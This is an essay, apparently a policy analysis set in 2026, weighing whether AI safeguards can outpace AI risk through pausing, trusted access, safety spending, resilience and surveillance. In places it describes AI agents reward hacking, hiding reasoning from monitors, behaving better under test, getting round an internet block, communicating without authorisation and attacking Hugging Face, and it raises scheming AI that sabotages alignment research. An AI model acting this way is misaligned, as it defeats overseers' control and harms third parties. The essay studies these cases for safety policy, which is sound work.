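If the monitor caught less than about 45 per cent of the new model's misaligned actions, the new model would be more dangerous than the old one, despite behaving better. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can say where Astra falls in the table. The fall from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent may also overstate the improvement if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

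The problem may be worse in unreleased models. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report from late November, in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models show signs of hiding their reasoning or writing explanations that merely satisfy human monitors. Anonymous claims are weak evidence, but these agree with what OpenAI published about Astra.

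Outsiders have begun to test models too. In December the company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 safety tests (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, or "reward hacking". Another covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

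| Test | Best result | Worst result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | 2.3% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Some developers do far better than others on the same tests, which suggests that much of the danger comes from developers who don't use methods that already exist. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Even the best results may not hold against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attack on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, a success rate of 2.3 per cent within 15 attacks would rise to 79 per cent within 1,000.

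### Researchers at four dollars an hour

AI can also help make AI safer. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they were given to work on. These included deception, reward hacking, flattering the user's opinions and obeying prompt injections.

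For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote down a new training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests. On each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

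The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third would have an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. A method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

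For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improvements from optimising for one test alone didn't carry over, which is a reason to doubt any developer who reports success on a single benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, and a researcher costs $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about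 $960, less than one researcher working for eight hours.

The contest was unfair to the people, who couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

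A larger limitation is that the agents worked only on failures researchers already knew how to measure. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the Hugging Face incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Only reward hacking is clearly among the ten failures the agents worked on. The main experiments also used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. A method that makes a small model honest might not work on a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

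### Promises and budgets

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these commitments are voluntary, so a company can weaken them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

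A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take over. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the promise lapses when competition gives companies the most reason to cut corners.

Some later changes aimed to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it would isolate its test environments better and spend much more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning. It also set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have, and proposed that developers publish how well they oversee their agents. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the proposed figures include how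 much agent activity a company monitors, how long a review takes and how often agents' behaviour is flagged. Those numbers would help outsiders estimate c, especially if every developer reported them in the same way.

Companies still do much of the testing of their own models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November. Anthropic argued the same month that common tests, which often check whether a model refuses a single harmful request, may miss what it does over a long conversation.

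Figures on safety spending are scarce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, while research driven by AI took about 12 per cent. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* instead says that 6 to 12 per cent of computing resources went to safety monitoring. The disclosure is a poor basis for comparing companies if journalists can read it in two ways.

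The 6 per cent figure covers one company in one week and uses that company's own definition of safety. The definition matters because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Staff numbers would have the same problem, and the main developers don't seem to publish comparable figures.

Still, 6 per cent could be a great deal of money. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, safety's share would be about $300 million in three months, or three times what Ord thought the whole world spent on reducing existential risk in 2020. Much of safety's share presumably goes to more ordinary problems than existential risk. The 6 per cent figure covers only one week, so it can't show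 whether safety's share is shrinking, which would widen the gap.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the company shifts computing power from customers to safety research early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent in one version of the model and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. Slowing capability research as well would lower the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on an assumption about how much each unit of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured for advanced systems.

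### Which kind of research is easier to automate?

If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the gap will widen even with a constant budget. Engadget reports that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In February the share was close to zero. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help safety researchers just as much.

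One reason to doubt this is that capability is easier to check than safety. Researchers can test whether a model writes better programs by counting how many tests its programs pass. Safety research often tries to show that a model has no hidden flaw, and a bad method may look like a good one until something goes wrong. The Hugging Face agents spent most of their effort on convincing a scorer that they had done the work properly. An automated safety researcher with the same habits might produce models that pass every safety test but are still dangerous. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding some tests from their agents and having another model check their code. They accept that automation is riskier where people can't judge the results.

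The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds the possibility of scheming, in which an AI works against its overseers while pretending to cooperate. Such an AI could do excellent alignment research on every problem except the one that would expose its scheming.

There are also reasons to expect AI labour to help safety research more than capability research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of people holds safety research back, because the field has far more promising ideas than researchers to test them. Cheap AI labour removes that shortage. The paper's agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Many safety experiments also need little compute, as the half-hour training runs showed, whereas major advances in capability may need enormous experiments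 that extra labour can't replace. Agents could also improve the methods used to check them, for example by building better tests for deception.

AI could speed up safety research less than capability research if people have to check more of the safety work. Suppose AI makes some parts of research ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If it can speed up 90 per cent of capability research, that research goes 5.3 times faster overall. If it can speed up only 60 per cent of safety research, because people have to check the rest, safety research goes 2.2 times faster. Companies would then have to multiply their safety effort by about 2.4 for both to speed up equally. If a shortage of chips held up capability research instead, safety research would have the advantage.

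So far the evidence favours automation for known and measurable failures. There is little evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test for, and these would make up a growing share of the danger as agents dealt with the others.

### Does slow adoption give safeguards time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a race between AI and its safeguards. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need time to turn them into useful products, and people and organisations need even longer to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, such as hospitals, because regulators, courts and customers demand evidence that a system is reliable.

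In the formula, N × L grows slowly because few people will hand a dangerous task to an agent with a high p. Safeguards then have time to develop, as they did for earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect familiar measures such as audits, limits on what a system can access, and human approval for important actions to provide much of the protection. Both also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, so the group behind its cautious verdict included critics of the more alarming view.

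Adoption of AI has been fast but shallow. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues say that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses it. Using AI can also mean only asking an assistant for a recipe, which is very different from letting it run a power station.

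Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar view of the Hugging Face incident. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. It also accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will. On this reading, the incident was a serious security failure, and companies already know many of the remedies. If OpenAI had stopped its tests after the alert on 27 June, the attack in July would probably not have happened.

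But slow adoption could not have prevented that attack. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible, and the company that was attacked had not chosen to use it. Adoption is also fast inside AI companies. Ghaffary reports that about 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies better to hospitals and power stations than to the laboratories where companies build and test their most capable models. In those laboratories, the time available for safeguards depends on how quickly the developer notices a problem, and in July OpenAI did not notice until a week after the attack had peaked.

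## What could make mitigation grow faster than risk?

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had weeks to notice what its agents were doing and didn't. Some proposals would give people more time by slowing dangerous technology. Others would speed up safeguards, pay for more of them, or make failures less damaging.

### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government that can't stop a dangerous invention may still be able to ensure that a defense against it arrives first. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters more for the distant future than the overall pace of progress, because physical limits will eventually stop growth anyway.

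*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies, such as code locks on nuclear weapons, make a dangerous technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from the danger. Substitutes, such as the replacements for CFCs, provide the same benefit with less danger.

Solar power is good evidence that governments can get a mitigating technology developed sooner. Germany and later China subsidised solar panels long before they could compete with coal, and panel prices fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. But global emissions set records afterwards, because a cheap substitute for fossil fuels doesn't help until people stop burning them.

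It is often hard to tell in advance which technologies are protective. In 2017 researchers including Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, aiming to make AI do what people intend. The method also made language models much easier to sell, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which set off the current AI race.

A dual-use technology can still be worth having. Suppose some research raises defence by 10 per cent and dangerous capability by 4 per cent. If the hazard rate responds equally to both, it falls by about 5 per cent. If it responds three times as strongly to capability as to defence, it rises by about 2 per cent. Masks and air filters are safer choices because attackers gain almost nothing from them.

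Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of the strategy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wants people to build tools that protect everyone without giving a central authority power over them. Examples include systems that clean indoor air and software that programmers can prove correct. The market undersupplies such tools for the reasons Leigh gave, so public or charitable money would have to fund many of them.

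Buterin doubts this will be enough if AI advances very quickly. In 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. That would require a good deal of central control.

### Letting defenders go first

AI companies can also give defenders earlier or less restricted access to a new model. Under a trusted-access programme, a company checks each applicant's identity and work, gives approved defenders the model or a version that refuses fewer requests, and monitors how they use it. Everyone else waits or gets a more restricted version.

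A company that holds back a model can lose some of its lead over competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

A four-month trusted-access release gives maintainers about 120 days before everyone gets the model. Moody's found that half of organisations took at least 87 days to install a patch for a flaw under attack. If organisations install patches at the same speed during the head start, maintainers have only about a month to find a flaw and publish a fix if half of organisations are to install it in time. A head start therefore helps much more with a browser that updates itself than with a hospital's old server.

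The programmes can also leave out people who need them most, such as the maintainers of small projects. Admitting more people would help but make leaks more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1 per cent chance of letting the model reach an attacker, the chance of at least one leak would be 39 per cent with 50 organisations and over 99 per cent with 500.

Another worry is that a private company decides whom to trust. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool bought by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have a long-running feud. OpenAI reversed the decision in December after agreeing on stronger protections, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The dispute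 concerned ordinary commercial access, but a company could cut off a defender in the same way.

A public body could set the criteria, hear appeals and reserve places for people who maintain widely used free software. That would make selection more accountable, though a government might favour its own intelligence agencies, which can also exploit unpatched flaws.

### Slowing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safeguards could catch up. His first reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

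Amodei thought a pause made little sense when an earlier open letter called for one in 2023. The models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about how more capable systems might fail. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

This reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown forever, because next year's models will teach researchers even more. The best time to slow down is probably when models are capable enough that their failures are informative but not yet disastrous. The Hugging Face attack was informative and did little economic damage, which suggests that models are at that stage now.

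Slower growth in capability narrows the gap between capability and safeguards, even if safeguards take just as long to develop. If safeguards trail by a year and capability doubles every 4.6 months, capability grows sixfold in that year, compared with 2.5-fold if it doubles every 9.2 months.

Amodei's plan has three parts:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators about the same access as its employees.
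- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first part. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk also agreed with Amodei, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). The second part may need a change in the law, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can break competition rules.

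Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back. China has some reason for suspicion. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

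On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the accord but now wants legislation.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay.

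### What the pauses have achieved

The companies had already begun to slow down on their own.

| When (2026) | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round an internet block |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks |

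*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that the September pause lasted 11 days. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI resumed only after tightening security and barring internet access.

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November and said the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by January. The delay was still in force in early December. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capability to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. Smaller experiments have continued, which will make up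 for part of the delay.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company kept releasing products. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

The embedded evaluators are meant to make such claims verifiable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies haven't given the evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He supports compulsory audits too, but worries that a company could satisfy the auditors without revealing much.

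A six-week delay is also small compared with the recent speedup in AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all of that progress had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still have advanced about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the earlier pace.

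A compulsory waiting period could do more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it needed each one to build the next.

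| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait barely matters at first but becomes a limit if AI can build its successor within days. With a 90-day wait, a company could build at most about four generations a year. However, it could still use the previous generation to improve its models, and it would have an incentive to label capability research as safety work because the rule exempts safety work.

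Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

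OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports. Perplexity also doesn't track every danger, since a small model trained specifically for hacking could be dangerous despite mediocre perplexity.

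### Would rivals simply overtake?

According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by one month, a six-week pause delays the arrival of the most capable model by only a month. The pause may still prevent an accident at Anthropic, but it does little to stop criminals from misusing whichever model is best.

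A rule for all American companies would give mitigation more time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to pace development. Amodei believes the American lead is large enough to allow precautions, and thezvi thinks it is larger than Amodei suggests.

A longer or deeper slowdown would need China's cooperation. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The best-known one, between the United States and the Soviet Union, eliminated a class of missiles but collapsed in 2019. The White House has begun setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

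Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 62 million people die every year, and if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 6 million more people die. The same delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points, since 0.08 per cent of the world's population is over 6 million people. That would be a small reduction, but nobody can show that a given delay would achieve it.

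Existing risks continue during a pause, but at the hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, a six-week pause adds a risk of only about 0.01 per cent.

### How much is safety worth?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from what the American government already pays to save lives. Its agencies value a safety measure at about $10 million for each death they expect it to prevent. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth

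1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. GDP per person is about $85,000 a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces risk. In his baseline case, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which people will face once, about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years.

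| Change to the baseline | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A future generation as large as today's population also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, the figure Leigh quoted. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

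However, these recommendations look too high even if Jones's assumptions are right. In his baseline, spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $85,000. The model in the March 2025 version of the paper seems to include the safety benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If we include all ten years of lost consumption, the same equation gives an optimal spend of zero in the baseline. It gives 15.8 per cent again if the risk is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Ord also estimates the risk from AI at 10 per cent, but over a century.

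There is still a strong case for spending more, because current spending is so low. Ord put world spending at about $100 million in 2020, while 1 per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it prevents 100 deaths on average. For the American population, that means lowering the risk of extinction by only about 3 in 10 million. The first extra billion is easy to justify, but spending hundreds of billions requires either a high estimate of the risk or good evidence that the spending would reduce it.

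Governments could start with projects whose effects they can measure, such as ventilation and disease surveillance. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who found that reducing the risk of extinction from biology can compare favourably with ordinary health spending. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI safety. Money can't quickly produce experienced researchers, and companies might relabel ordinary product work as safety.

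### Preparing for failures nobody predicted

Resilience depends less on predicting which danger comes next. Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling access to AI will get harder, and they describe three ways for a society to adapt. People can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, police can arrest a fraudster who plans to imitate an executive's voice, a bank can confirm large transfers through a separate channel, and an insurer can repay the victim. If each measure independently halved the harm, an eighth of it would remain.

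Remedies need the least foresight. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware, a fire or an employee's mistake without having predicted which would happen.

Preparation has greatly reduced cyclone deaths in Bangladesh. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. The country then built shelters and a warning system, and trained volunteers to spread the alarm. A comparably powerful cyclone in 2007 killed about 3,400. Storms differ in where and when they hit, but preparation clearly accounts for much of the drop in deaths.

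Cyclones hit Bangladesh every few years, which kept people in practice and reminded politicians to fund preparations. Resilience is harder to maintain against something that has never happened. It also can't reverse an extinction, though it might stop a smaller disaster from growing into one. But backups and clean air are useful in ordinary years too, so they are easier to defend in a budget than measures that help only in a catastrophe.

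### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers a much more drastic remedy for a world in which a few people could destroy civilisation. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software looks for signs that someone is preparing mass destruction and alerts an official, who can listen in and send police. He calculates that if monitoring one person cost around $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He would also strengthen global governance, because police can't stop two governments from starting a nuclear war.

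AI makes surveillance of the world's population more practical, since software can review more recordings than any police force could. But if it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officials would have about 8,000 innocent people to investigate every day. Surveillance would also have to cover every country, because an attacker could work in any country that refused it.

The worst danger of a surveillance system is that whoever controls it could use it to stay in power for ever. Bostrom acknowledges this, and Ord counts permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe. Suppose surveillance cut the yearly risk from lone attackers from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. It would still make the world less safe overall if it added more than a 0.09 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. We have no good way to estimate either number, but nobody has yet found an easy way to destroy civilisation,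 while dictators have misused surveillance many times.

Bostrom argues that if such a weapon appeared, people might have to choose between surveillance and devastation, but he doesn't recommend building the panopticon now. Monitoring a few materials is a much less dangerous alternative. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can examine its customers without monitoring everyone's private life.

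### Which strategies work together?

Slowing AI development and spending more on safety make each other more effective. If a company increases its safety staff by half and gives them 20 per cent more time before the next model, they can do 80 per cent more work. Extra time achieves little if everyone keeps working on capability, so the engineers Anthropic moved are as important as the six weeks. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, and such a tax would also slow capability progress somewhat. Slower AI progress could also allow more time to secure biological laboratories, according to the economics blog Noahpinion.

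Trusted access fits well with resilience, because defenders can use the head start to prepare before everyone has the model. It fits less well with Buterin's version of protective technology, since he wants tools that people can run without anyone's permission. Releasing a defensive tool openly after a few months is a reasonable compromise if the tool gives attackers little help.

Pausing training can hurt defenders by delaying their next tool. Delaying general release avoids this if defenders get the finished model early, but it doesn't prevent accidents during training, which is when OpenAI's agents caused trouble. Companies may need to pause training when they can't contain a model and delay release when they fear misuse.

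The sharpest conflict is between decentralised defence, which gives people protection that no government can switch off, and universal surveillance, which gives governments inescapable power over them. Restricting China's access to chips also makes an agreement with China harder to reach, although it may make a slowdown safer for the United States if talks fail.

The strategies also differ in how much agreement they need. A school can buy air filters on its own, and one company can give defenders early access to its models. Slowing frontier AI development for more than a few months requires agreement among several companies and probably two rival governments.
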